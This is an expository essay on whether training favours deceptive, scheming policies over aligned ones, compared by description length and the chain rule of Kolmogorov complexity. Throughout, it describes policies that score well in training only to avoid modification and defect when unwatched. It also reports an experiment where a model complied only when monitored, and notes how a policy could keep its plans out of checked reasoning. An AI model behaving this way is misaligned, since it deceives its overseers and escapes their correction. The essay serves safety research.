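# Amortization Arguments in Comparing the Complexity of Aligned and Deceptive Policies

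## Aligned and deceptive policies and the costs on which they are compared

Developers of a modern AI system choose a neural network and a measure of success, and a training process, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps until its outputs score well. The result is a policy, a rule for turning inputs into outputs. Some AI safety researchers worry about policies that score well in training only as a means to a different, longer-term goal. They call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. Such a policy can score exactly as well as an aligned one, which scores well because it pursues what its developers intend. To predict which kind of policy training will produce, researchers have compared how long a description each needs and how much computation each performs.

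In comparisons of aligned and deceptive policies, an amortization argument holds that a component such as planning machinery adds little or no extra complexity to a deceptive policy, because an aligned policy needs the same machinery for its ordinary work. The term comes from bookkeeping, where amortizing a cost means charging it once and spreading it over many uses.

### Why training scores do not separate them

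CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a gold coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same score. When they then moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the wall. Shah and colleagues (2022) reproduced the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

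None of this is deception. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out about a similar case that a scheming agent would have to understand the training process and go for the coins as part of a plan to gain power later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) uses the game to set up that harder case. He supposes that the developers keep moving the coin, and vary everything else too, until only policies that fully represent what the developers want can score perfectly. All the remaining policies collect the coin in every training level, but some may do so for an ulterior reason that their behaviour in training will not reveal.

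An example from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) shows why collecting the coin could serve some other goal. Training rewards a robot on a three-by-three grid for reaching corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training can modify the robot only after the first and second episodes. If it heads for B at once, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times. The example assumes the paper's conditions for deceptive alignment: the robot's goal extends beyond a single update of the network, the robot has some model of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

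A recent experiment shows the same ambiguity in a large language model. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) first gave the model Kimi K2.6 a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, along with knowledge of how oversight works. They then rewarded it for following company rules that worked against some users' interests, such as a sales playbook that pushed a paid plan on people who needed only the free one. They monitored every training episode, so "comply always" and "comply only when watched" earned identical reward. Across three environments, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance grew from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95. A control model without the implanted traits, given the same reinforcement learning, showed no such behaviour in two of the environments and some in the third, which the researchers attributed to rule-following.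 Since the reward favoured neither policy, what the network already contained determined which one it learned. The researchers implanted the goal deliberately, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often ordinary training would produce the same result.

Inductive bias is a training process's tendency to prefer some policies over others that fit the training data equally well. Hubinger illustrates it with a classifier trained on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another. Colour and shape predict the labels equally well, but swapping the colours shows that the network learned colour. Mallen and Shlegeris make the same distinction in general terms in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Selection favours patterns of cognition that produce high-scoring behaviour, and "implicit priors" over those patterns affect which ones result.

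Inductive bias could depend on the order in which a network learns things, so that chance events early in training determine the final policy. Training could also reach much the same simple solution by any route, because the bias depends on properties of the finished policy. Comparisons of total complexity assume this second account, and researchers disagree about how well it describes gradient descent.

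### Three policies that collect the coin

Suppose developers want a network to collect gold coins, and they reward it for exactly that. Hubinger distinguishes three policies that would all earn the maximum reward. Here, a policy's goal is whatever in its computation ranks outcomes and so steers its actions.

An **internally aligned** policy has a specification of the goal, gold coins, built into the part of the network that ranks outcomes, and it acts on that specification directly.

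A **corrigibly aligned** policy has a goal something like "whatever the developers are asking for", and works out that this means coins. Its goal is a pointer, a short reference to something already represented in its world model, which is the part of the network that represents facts about the world, including people and training. A pointer can pick out the wrong thing, as in Hubinger's example of a duck that follows the first thing it sees after hatching, which is usually its mother. Elsewhere in the field, "corrigible" describes a system that accepts correction from its programmers.

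A **deceptive** policy has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting as many stamps as possible over the coming decades. It collects coins because its world model includes the fact that training modifies networks that leave coins behind. Once it computes that it no longer faces modification, it starts collecting stamps instead. Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, compares it to a student at etiquette school who cares only about eating sweets but behaves impeccably in order to graduate.

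Internally aligned and corrigibly aligned policies are hard to distinguish. Carlsmith observes that gold coins are themselves part of a world model, so a goal of collecting coins could equally be a pointer to them, and doubts that "direct representation" is a distinct category. Hubinger largely conceded the point in a comment on Carlsmith's draft. Hubinger thinks goals will almost always be pointers, and includes the internally aligned case mainly for teaching, because many people assume it by default. Hubinger therefore cares most about the comparison between the corrigibly aligned policy and the deceptive one.

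A network might also acquire reward as its goal, a possibility Carlsmith treats separately. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds patchworks of narrower motivations that together produce behaviour about as well suited to training as a schemer's.

A deceptive policy is also much more specific than a model that outputs falsehoods. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model could produce this same sentence for three reasons. It may lack the facts and generate something plausible, it may have the facts but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Even the third case need not involve deceptive alignment, which concerns why a policy performs well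 in training. The coin-collecting policy whose goal is stamps may never produce a false sentence.

### Weights and activations

Several of the arguments depend on whether a network holds a piece of information in its weights or in its activations. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed after training, and the network applies the same weights to every input. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from a particular input, so they vary with the input.

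A questioner at Hubinger's talk suggested that a deceptive model must be strictly more complex than an aligned one, since it needs its own goal as well as a model of the training process. Hubinger replied that it needs strictly more computation, which is different from being more complex. On his account, the weights of the deceptive coin-collector have to specify the goal of collecting stamps, a world model and a general ability to reason from ends to means. They need not specify that it should collect coins, because the network can derive that afresh from its world model, and the conclusion then exists only in the activations.

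| Policy | Goal specified in the weights | Worked out while running |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Gold coins, in full | Nothing further about the goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | A pointer to what the developers want | That the developers want gold coins |
| Deceptive | Stamps, over the long term | That scoring well now serves stamps later, that coins score well, and whether it is safe to stop |

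### Measures of cost, and priors built on them

**Description length** is the number of bits needed to specify a policy in some fixed language. Hubinger thinks of it as the length of the code needed to write out the algorithm the weights implement, as if one translated the network into Python and measured the program. The length depends on the language, but theorists often ignore this because a program can begin with a translator from one language to another, which adds only a constant. Carlsmith is unsure when such constants can safely be ignored. A few thousand bits are negligible compared with a whole network, but they could outweigh a fifty-bit difference between two goals.

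Carlsmith often works instead with the **number of parameters** that a network uses to encode an algorithm. This measure doesn't require the imaginary translation, and it counts something that is limited during training, though Carlsmith leaves open exactly how to count it. It differs from network size because two policies can have identical network architectures but use different numbers of parameters for a given job. Parameters that one job leaves free can improve performance elsewhere.

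**Running cost** is the computation that a policy performs on an input. A standard network's size limits this computation, because an input passes through each layer once and a chain of reasoning with too many steps will not fit. Hubinger therefore describes speed as traditionally more of a hard cap than a gradual preference. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can carry out more steps.

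A program with a shorter description can take more computation to run. For example, one program for getting through a long maze lists every turn, so it is long but runs quickly. A program that searches for a path is shorter but needs a good deal of computation. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues use the maze to show how a preference for short descriptions can favour policies that search. They suggest that a penalty on computation time would disfavour such policies.

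A prior turns a cost into a probability. A **simplicity prior** gives more probability to policies with shorter descriptions, and in its standard form each extra bit halves a policy's probability. The reason is that each added binary digit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so the same probability has to stretch over twice as many. If $K(A)$ and $K(D)$ are the description lengths of an aligned and a deceptive policy that fit the training data equally well, the data cancel out and the odds are

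$$\frac{P(D)}{P(A)} = 2^{K(A)-K(D)}.$$

A deceptive policy that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable. Hubinger expresses the safety problem in bits. If training favours deception by 10 bits, developers might make up the difference with fairly modest interventions, but if it favours deception by 10,000 bits, they might have to rebuild the training process. Hubinger does not estimate the actual figure.

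A theorem called the Levin bound is similar to the halving rule and applies to neural networks. According to Carlsmith, it implies that randomly drawn weights implement a function $f$ with probability at most $2^{-K(f)+O(1)}$, where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $f$. Because this is only an upper bound, it makes complicated functions improbable but does not guarantee that simple ones are probable.

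A **speed prior** gives more probability to policies that compute less. The amount of computation can be measured as the most a policy performs on any input or as the average over inputs. The choice matters for a policy that reasons at length only on rare occasions, because its average can be far below its maximum.

In the 2019 paper, the two priors already favor different policies. A deceptive or corrigibly aligned policy may have a shorter description than an internally aligned one because it can infer part of its task from its surroundings, but it may take more computation to run for the same reason. Ideally, one would compare the policies' totals to see which effect is larger, but nobody can measure the description length of a whole trained network, let alone a hypothetical one, so the arguments compare only the differences between policies. Every competent coin-collector has to recognize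 walls and enemies, predict where a jump will land and plan a route. Hubinger even gives all three policies the same world model and planning procedure, so that only their goals differ. The reasoning that leads from stamps to coins might use that same planner, or it might need separate machinery. Before comparing what remains, one has to decide which computations can be left out because both policies need them.

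## How a shared cost is removed from a comparison, and when that is valid

Write $S$ for the cost of everything that an aligned and a deceptive policy both contain and need, $A$ for whatever else the aligned policy costs, and $D$ for whatever else the deceptive policy costs. Then

$$\text{aligned} = S + A, \qquad \text{deceptive} = S + D,$$

and the difference between the totals is $A - D$. Since $S$ has dropped out, nobody has to know how large it is.

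Suppose the shared part (perception, a world model, a planner) takes 900 bits to describe. The aligned policy needs another 60 bits for its goal. The deceptive policy needs only 40 bits for its simpler goal, but it needs 30 more to test whether anyone is watching. The totals are 960 and 970 bits, so the aligned policy is 10 bits shorter, and a simplicity prior makes it about a thousand times as probable. The odds would be the same if the shared part took 900 billion bits.

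People disagree about whether a particular item belongs in $S$ and whether the complexity measure is additive, but not about the arithmetic. For description length, a theorem settles most of the second question.

### The chain rule

The theorem comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of its shortest description. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. That program is written $x^*$. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it, but most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input, without counting the length of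 $y$. These definitions also apply to functions, and so to policies.

The chain rule concerns the cost of describing two things together:

$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) + O(1).$$

One describes $x$, then describes $y$ given $x^*$, the shortest program for $x$. *The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026) explains that conditioning on $x^*$ keeps the error down to a constant, whereas conditioning on $x$ itself lets the error grow with the logarithm of the complexity. *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) shows that $x^*$ contains the same information as $x$ together with $K(x)$, the length of $x^*$. If a component's shortest description were a trillion bits long, writing down that length would take about 40 bits, so the error from conditioning on $x$ alone could hide a 40-bit difference between two policies.

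To apply the rule to a policy $\pi$ and a component $S$, describe the pair in both orders:

$$K(S) + K(\pi \mid S^*) = K(\pi) + K(S \mid \pi^*) + O(1).$$

Rearranging gives

$$K(\pi) = K(S) + K(\pi \mid S^*) - K(S \mid \pi^*) + O(1).$$

The term with the minus sign is the number of bits of $S$ that remain unspecified once one has the policy's shortest program. Suppose the planner sits in that program as a recognisable block, so that a short fixed program can read it off. Then this term is itself only a constant, and

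$$K(\pi) = K(S) + K(\pi \mid S^*) + O(1).$$

If the same holds for the aligned policy $\pi_A$ and the deceptive policy $\pi_D$, subtracting one equation from the other gives the exact form of the amortization argument:

$$K(\pi_A) - K(\pi_D) = K(\pi_A \mid S^*) - K(\pi_D \mid S^*) + O(1).$$

So $A$ and $D$ are conditional complexities, the information needed to specify each policy given the shared part $S$. The derivation also gives the size of the error when a policy does not contain $S$. If the aligned policy is unrelated to $S$, the omitted term is as large as $K(S)$, and the shortened formula overstates the aligned policy's length by $K(S)$.

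### How large the constant can be

A constant can be ignored in a theory about strings that grow without limit, but it may be larger than the difference in complexity between two particular policies, one aligned and one deceptive.

Part of it is the length of a translator between programming languages. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory is "inherently asymptotic" and that saying that a single string has a definite complexity "is not very meaningful".

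For actual figures one can turn to John Tromp, in *Binary Lambda Calculus*, which describes a minimal programming language that Tromp invented in 2004 to make complexity concrete. Its universal machine, the program that can run every other program, takes only 232 bits. In this language, Tromp gives an explicit program which proves that

$$K(x,y) \le K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) + 657.$$

This is the easy half of the chain rule. Proving the other half requires simulating infinitely many programs in parallel and assigning codewords as they halt, and Tromp leaves the constant for that half as $O(1)$. The translation constants are similar in size. For example, an interpreter for Brainfuck, another tiny language, takes 829 bits in a byte-based version of Tromp's language.

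The 657 bits are an upper bound, because they are the length of one program that does the job and a shorter one might exist. Some of the error may also be common to both policies and cancel, but this isn't guaranteed, and the error is in an exponent. If one policy leads by 10 bits and the uncertainty is several hundred bits, either policy could be the more probable one. Hubinger contrasts a 10-bit bias towards deception with a 10,000-bit bias. The theorem could plausibly support a claim about the 10,000-bit bias, but it is too coarse to support one about the 10-bit bias.

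One way around the problem is to fix a language in advance and measure lengths in it, as the 900-bit example does. The sums are then exact, but someone has to explain why training should favour policies that are short in that language. Computing $K$ can't settle a close case either, because no program computes it for every string, as Grünwald and Vitányi prove. A compression program can give an upper bound on $K$, but comparing two upper bounds does not show which true length is smaller.

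### Three kinds of amortization

Sharing can save description length, computation or training experience, and arguments about deceptive policies sometimes slide from one to another.

**One description can serve several functions.** In Tromp's language, a program that prints a string twice needs at most 66 bits more than the string's length, however long the string is. Similarly, if a deceptive policy uses a planner both to reach coins and to reason about training, its program can save bits by containing the planner only once, plus the instructions that call it in each place.

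A policy can reuse the result of one computation on many inputs. Suppose it works out that collecting coins serves its long-term goal, stores the conclusion, and uses it over the next thousand episodes. The computation spent on that reasoning then averages a thousandth of the total per episode. Saving bits in the policy's description does not guarantee this saving in computation, because a policy with a single description of its planner may still run that planner afresh on every input. Whether trained models store such conclusions is a separate empirical question.

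One skill can serve many training tasks, which saves on the training experience needed to acquire it. For example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesises that as training grows, reinforcement learning will push models towards tracking whatever grades them, because doing so reliably earns high reward under almost any reward function. A trick that works in one video game earns credit only in that game, but a habit of asking what the grader rewards can earn credit in all of them, even if it takes longer to describe than any single trick.

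The chain rule does not directly account for this last kind of amortization. Under a simplicity prior, a skill's description takes the same number of bits whether the skill helps on one task or ten thousand. A skill that helps on many tasks is worth those bits because the alternative is a separate trick for each task. When training builds a policy gradually, such a skill also receives more reinforcement because it improves many scores at once. An argument from usefulness across tasks to a claim about description length needs a step connecting the two.

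### Testing the subtraction

The argument for leaving a planner out of the comparison because both policies have one can fail in several ways.

First, the component has to be **the same in both policies**. A planner that looks ahead to the end of a game level may have little in common with one that reasons about events decades away, even if both are called planners. If the deceptive policy needs the stronger planner and the aligned policy needs only the weaker one, $S$ should include only the core they share, and the bits that let the planner look further ahead belong in $D$.

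Two objects can also share information that cannot be written down separately. When two stretches of a long random string overlap, the shared information is the overlap, which can be written down on its own. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) gives a case where this fails, using a plane whose coordinates come from a finite number system with $2^n$ elements. A typical point takes about $2n$ bits to describe, $n$ for each coordinate, and a typical line also takes about $2n$. If the point lies on the line, the pair takes only about $3n$ bits, because someone who knows the line needs just $n$ more bits to locate the point on it. The point and the line therefore share about $n$ bits of information. Yet no string containing about $n$ bits of information can be computed both from the point and from the line with only a few extra bits in each case.

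Gács and Körner were the first to construct pairs of this kind. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) adds that two pairs can have the same individual, joint and conditional complexities even though only one of them has an extractable common part. So even if someone showed that an aligned network greatly helps in compressing a deceptive one, it would not follow that the two contain a common planner that can be removed from the comparison.

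The comparison itself survives this. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the chain rule in both orders, and from it one gets

$$K(\pi_A) - K(\pi_D) = K(\pi_A \mid \pi_D^*) - K(\pi_D \mid \pi_A^*) + O(1),$$

with no mention of a component. What fails is the method of estimating the difference by listing parts. Amortization arguments almost always proceed by listing parts, so for them the failure is serious.

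**Both policies must also need the component** to do well in training. An aligned policy could contain it without needing it, but a simplicity prior gives most weight to the shortest aligned policies, which leave out whatever they don't need. In the 900-bit example, the test for being watched counts against the deceptive policy only because the aligned policy doesn't need it. But an aligned policy might well need something similar. A coding agent, for example, has to know whether its commands reach a sandbox or a live system, because deleting a database is harmless in one and disastrous in the other.

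If the aligned policy also needs the test, the test's 30 bits move into the shared part and the deceptive policy becomes the simpler one. The aligned policy is simpler again if the deceptive policy also has to store a 25-bit cached conclusion, for instance that good behaviour now serves its goal later.

| Assumption | Aligned policy | Deceptive policy | Odds under a simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|---|
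| Only the deceptive policy needs the test | 900 + 60 = 960 bits | 900 + 40 + 30 = 970 bits | About 1,000 to 1 for aligned |
| Both need the test | 900 + 60 + 30 = 990 bits | 900 + 40 + 30 = 970 bits | About 1,000,000 to 1 for deceptive |
| Both need the test, and the deceptive policy stores a conclusion | 900 + 60 + 30 = 990 bits | 900 + 40 + 30 + 25 = 995 bits | 32 to 1 for aligned |

The deceptive policy's total is 970 bits in both of the first two rows. Only the aligned policy's total changes, and this shifts the odds by a factor of about a billion. An argument that deception is simple can therefore depend heavily on a claim about what aligned policies must be able to do, and people seldom examine that claim as closely.

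**The bits needed to connect a policy to the shared component** must also be counted. The conditional complexity $K(\pi \mid S^*)$ includes them automatically, because it covers everything required to get from the shared part to the finished policy, but estimates that add up named parts easily miss them. A policy that uses its planner for a new purpose needs a mechanism that gives the planner the right input and sends its output to the right place. Picking out one concept from a million in a world model takes about 20 bits if all are equally easy to refer to. In the second row of the table, suppose that converting the sandbox detector into a test for human observers takes a further 12 bits. The deceptive total then rises to 982, and its lead falls from 20 bits to 8.

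Next, **both sides of the comparison have to be measured in the same resource**. A deceptive policy can cache the conclusion, which takes bits of description, or derive it on each input, which takes computation. Counting both the bits and the computation counts the conclusion twice. Leaving out the bits because the policy derives the conclusion, and the computation because the policy caches it, omits the conclusion entirely. Steps of computation and bits of description have no natural conversion rate, so a combined total needs an explicit one.

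Program length and parameter count both measure the size of a description, but they can also differ. A Python program can call a planner a second time with one short line. In a standard network, a planner in the early layers cannot run again in the late ones during the same pass. The network may need a second copy of the planner in its weights, or it may have to write out an intermediate result and process it in another pass. The planner may therefore be counted once in program length but twice in parameters. Carlsmith raises a related doubt about Hubinger's accounting, which is that the reasoning that makes deception advantageous could require extra parameters as well as extra running time.

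### When the cheapest version does not come apart

Even if both policies need a component, its complexity can be subtracted from both only if the simplest version of each contains it as a separate part. Engineers build systems out of separate modules partly so that people can understand them. A search for the simplest system does not select for understandability, so it may find a single mechanism that does two jobs without a separate part for either.

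A theorem that Uhlig published in 1974 gives a striking example. It concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and which differ from the circuits that researchers look for inside neural networks. The cost of a Boolean circuit is its number of gates. Take any function $f$ that turns $n$ bits into a single bit. A circuit with on the order of $2^n/n$ gates can always compute it, and the hardest functions need that many. One would expect a circuit that computes $f$ on $r$ separate inputs at once to need about $r$ times as many. Kretschmer (2022), in *Quantum Mass Production Theorems*, states Uhlig's result: for every $f$, and for any number of copies up to

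$$r = 2^{o(n/\log n)},$$

a circuit with $O(2^n/n)$ gates computes all $r$ answers. The permitted $r$ grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. The leading constant does not grow with $r$ either, so the extra copies add almost nothing to what a single copy of a worst-case function costs. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting and the Tightness of the Hardcore Theorem* (2024) describes the copies as computed "for free".

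The proof that Kretschmer summarises is short, and its simplest case is easy to follow. The task is to compute $f(x)$ and $f(y)$. Split $f$ into two half-sized functions, $f_0$ for inputs whose first bit is 0 and $f_1$ for inputs whose first bit is 1. The obvious method builds both halves for $x$ and both again for $y$, four half-sized circuits in all. Uhlig's method builds three:

$$g_0 = f_0, \qquad g_1 = f_0 \oplus f_1, \qquad g_2 = f_1,$$

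where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If $x$ begins with 0 and $y$ with 1, then $g_0$ handles $x$ and $g_2$ handles $y$. If both begin with 0, $g_0$ still handles $x$, and $g_1(y) \oplus g_2(y)$ gives $f_0(y)$, because the two appearances of $f_1$ cancel. If both begin with 1, $g_0(x) \oplus g_1(x)$ gives $f_1(x)$, and $g_2$ handles $y$. In the remaining case one swaps $x$ and $y$. The circuit never uses any of the three blocks on both inputs.

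Three half-sized circuits are together about as large as one and a half copies of $f$, while the obvious method uses two copies. Splitting on the first $k$ bits gives $2^k + 1$ blocks, each about $1/2^k$ of the full size. With $k = 10$ and a large $n$, there are 1,025 blocks, each roughly 1/1,024 of the full size, so computing two answers takes a circuit barely larger than computing one. Repeating the construction inside each block extends the result to more copies.

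The middle block $g_1$ helps compute $x$ on some inputs and $y$ on others, so no fixed set of gates is the circuit for $y$, and we cannot count the gates $y$ needs separately from those $x$ needs. We can still compare the circuit's total size with that of another circuit, but we cannot divide it into a shared part and an extra part for each answer. A deceptive policy might similarly use one planning mechanism both for its ordinary task and for reasoning about training, with no separate part for the latter. Adding up an estimate for each function would then overstate the deceptive policy's complexity. A corrigibly aligned policy could reuse a mechanism in the same way, since it also has to reason about more than the immediate task.

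The theorem compares the number of gates needed for many copies of $f$ with the number needed for the hardest functions on $n$ bits, which is about $2^n/n$. If $f$ already has a small circuit, as any function that a real network computes presumably does, computing the copies separately may take far fewer gates than that, and the theorem then does not guarantee a saving. Structured functions can still show savings, though. Kretschmer gives the example of multiplying a fixed $n \times n$ matrix of 0s and 1s by a vector of $n$ bits. For most matrices, a single multiplication needs at least on the order of $n^2/\log n$ gates. Doing $n$ of these multiplications one at a time by the ordinary method takes about $n^3$ gates, but doing them together is the same as multiplying two matrices, which takes fewer than about $n^{2.38}$.

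In other settings, complexity does add up across tasks. Theorists have proved "direct sum" results, under which $r$ tasks require about $r$ times as many bits as one, for query complexity (the number of input bits a procedure must read) and communication complexity (the number of bits separate parties must exchange). Whether complexity is additive therefore depends on the measure and the kind of task. Additivity for description length follows from the chain rule, up to a constant, but someone would have to show that it holds for the computation used to run a neural network.

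### Subtracting the shared part and diluting by it

Suppose the comparison passes all of these tests, and the deceptive policy comes out 50 bits shorter. Under a simplicity prior, the odds in its favour are $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion to one. Because $S$ is subtracted from the length of both policies, these odds are the same whether the shared part takes 900 bits or a trillion.

One can instead express the gap as a share of the whole. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits are one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters, which Carlsmith offers as one reason to think the advantage is very small. This is diluting by $S$, and the larger the shared part, the less the difference appears to matter. Both calculations are correct, but they point to opposite conclusions about whether 50 bits matter. Choosing between them requires an account of how selection responds to the difference.

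Subtracting is right if training resembles drawing policies at random from a simplicity prior and keeping one that fits the data. A policy can have many descriptions, most of them longer than necessary, and one might wonder whether counting them all would wash out a 50-bit gap. It does not, up to the usual constant. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) states the relevant result, Levin's coding theorem. Give every program a weight of one half raised to the power of its length, and add up the weights of all the programs that print $x$. If the sum is $Q(x)$, then

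$$K(x) = -\log_2 Q(x) + O(1).$$

The shortest program therefore fixes the total to within a constant factor. That factor may itself be large, for the same reasons as before.

If short descriptions matter only because they leave parameters free for other work, it is more accurate to say that the shared complexity dilutes the difference between the policies. Freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would improve the network's performance very slightly, and the ordinary randomness of training could easily hide the improvement. On this account, an amortization argument can be correct about which policy is simpler and still be no help in predicting which one training produces.

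Reward can make a trait more or less common without measuring it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple policy stored as a table of actions and trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers against one another. Reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, not on the trait itself. The researchers kept the reward function fixed and varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. Policies with short descriptions could become more common in the same way if they tended to score higher. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so claims like this need not rely on intuition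 alone.

When an aligned policy and a deceptive policy earn identical reward throughout training, reward cannot favour the shorter one, whether it is shorter by 50 bits or 50,000. Any preference between them has to come from the inductive bias.

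## The argument that aligned and deceptive models differ only in their goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that deceptive policies have the shortest descriptions, so training would favour them if it favours policies with short descriptions. The argument leaves out nearly everything in a trained network because aligned and deceptive policies share it, and compares only the complexity of their goals.

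### How the comparison comes down to the goal

Hubinger pictures a trained model as a world model, an optimization procedure that searches for ways to achieve a goal in that world model, and the goal itself. He doubts that real networks look like this, but expects conclusions drawn from the picture to generalise. Write $W$, $O$ and $G$ for the three parts. If a policy consists of them and nothing else, the chain rule gives

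$$K(\pi) = K(W) + K(O \mid W) + K(G \mid W, O) + O(1),$$

where the conditions stand for shortest programs, as in the exact statement of the rule.

Since Hubinger assumes training varied enough to eliminate every policy that misunderstands the world or what the developers want, the policies still in the running all need essentially the same world model. Developers also want the policy to do many different tasks, so every policy needs a general procedure for working out how to do them. With $W$ and $O$ the same on both sides, they cancel:

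$$K(\pi_A) - K(\pi_D) = K(G_A \mid W, O) - K(G_D \mid W, O) + O(1).$$

The remaining step is to find the simplest goal in each class. An internally aligned policy has to specify everything the developers want. A corrigibly aligned policy has to specify only a "ground truth", some feature of the world that always leads it to what the developers want. A deceptive policy can have any long-term goal, so it can have the simplest one.

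Hubinger thinks a good ground truth is hard to specify, so the corrigibly aligned policy's goal adds more complexity than it might seem to. A pointer meant for the developers' wishes could instead pick out what a certain computer stores, what a certain person says, or what anyone sitting in that person's chair says. These usually agree, so training can penalise the wrong pointers only if it includes cases where they differ. The right pointer needs enough detail to handle all those cases.

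Hubinger concludes that the deceptive policy is the simplest whenever the developers want something fairly complex. The gap should also grow as developers ask for more complicated things, because both kinds of aligned goal need longer descriptions while the description of the simplest long-term goal stays the same length.

Hubinger also makes the argument by counting policies, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell. There is only one way to be Jesus, but there are several ways to be Luther, who could be devoted to any of several equivalent Bibles, and a vast number of ways to be Pascal, who could care about anything as long as he fears hell. A larger class takes fewer bits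 to single out.

A simplicity prior connects the two versions. A class's probability is the sum of $2^{-K}$ over its members, so a thousand goals of 20 bits each have about the same total probability as one goal of 10 bits. Hubinger approximates each sum by its largest term, which comes from the simplest goal in the class. This approximation understates the probability of a class that contains a great many goals nearly as simple as its simplest, and the deceptive class is more likely to contain them than the aligned class.

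If the conclusion is right, developers start at a disadvantage of some number of bits and have to apply that much pressure toward alignment to get an aligned policy. Hubinger guesses that combining several models might supply ten bits. Checking a model's written reasoning might supply about two, because a deceptive policy that keeps its plans out of the text is only slightly more complex than one that writes them down. When a commenter asked about two or four times as much pressure against deception, Hubinger replied that this is only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were that small in either direction.

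### Counting the developers' goal twice

The most direct objection came in the comments from RobertKirk, a doctoral student in machine learning. A deceptive policy has to do what the developers want to get through training, so its world model must contain a full specification of what training rewards, and its planner must be able to refer to that specification. If the internally aligned policy keeps the specification in its goal and not in its world model, the two world models differ in size and do not cancel when the policies are compared. If the world models are the same, both contain the specification, and the aligned policy's goal can refer to it.

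In the notation above, the objection is that Hubinger counts $K(G_A)$, the number of bits needed to describe the aligned policy's goal from scratch, when the formula uses $K(G_A \mid W, O)$, the number needed once the world model is already in place. The second number can be much smaller. A definition of honesty might take thousands of bits, but if a network already represents honesty, specifying it as the goal takes only enough bits to pick out that representation.

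Earlier work on deceptive alignment supports the objection's main premise. *Deceptive Alignment*, part of a 2019 paper on learned optimization by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, argues that enough training in varied environments would plausibly force a network to represent the whole training objective. Its explanation of how a network with a different goal could still score well depends on this claim. But once the network represents the objective, an aligned policy can use that representation too.

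RobertKirk also thought that a network's goal would more likely be a weighted combination of concepts the network already uses to represent the world than something stored separately with its own vocabulary. Specifying such a combination takes relatively little extra information. Choosing six concepts from a million takes about 20 bits each, and giving each one an 8-bit weight brings the total to 168 bits. If "what the developers want" is already a single concept in the network, 20 bits are enough.

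### Working out the developers' goal at run time

RobertKirk repeated the objection under a later post, in which Hubinger had again claimed that training should favor deception as training objectives become more complex. Hubinger replied that a deceptive policy needs a pointer to the training objective but can construct it in its activations while it runs, so the weights don't have to contain it. A corrigibly aligned policy has to have its pointer in the weights because the pointer is its goal.

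RobertKirk replied that constructing the pointer afresh would require its own machinery, whose complexity might cancel the saving. RobertKirk also argued that if a deceptive policy contains a procedure that reliably works out what training rewards, an aligned policy could contain the same procedure and use the output as its goal. Its weights would then encode something like "do what the training process incentivises", which seems no more complex than an arbitrary long-term goal.

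Hubinger did not accept that the deceptive policy needs extra machinery. He argued that every competent policy has a general optimization procedure, and that any such procedure will find that doing what the developers want for now best serves a long-term goal. The deceptive policy otherwise needs only information about what the developers want, which every competent policy also has. RobertKirk could not see how a world model could contain this information without also containing something for a goal to point to.

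After a conversation with Hubinger, RobertKirk reported that he now agreed. The missing assumption was about the world model. If training selects only for simplicity, the world model could be extremely compact, perhaps little more than a model of physics, with the optimization procedure doing all the difficult computation at run time. An arbitrary simple goal would then be enough for a perfect score, whereas an aligned policy would have to encode the full training objective.

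For example, a policy could know the laws of physics and want as much hydrogen as possible, with nothing in its weights representing a developer, a reward or a coin. It predicts the consequences of each action it could take and finds that leaving the coin behind leads, through a long chain of physical events, to less hydrogen, so it takes the coin. It has responded correctly to its developers without having a definition of a developer. It also has no separate procedure that outputs "what training rewards", so an aligned policy has no such procedure to reuse. To want what the developers want, the aligned policy would need to specify in physical terms which lumps of matter are developers and which of their states count as wanting something.

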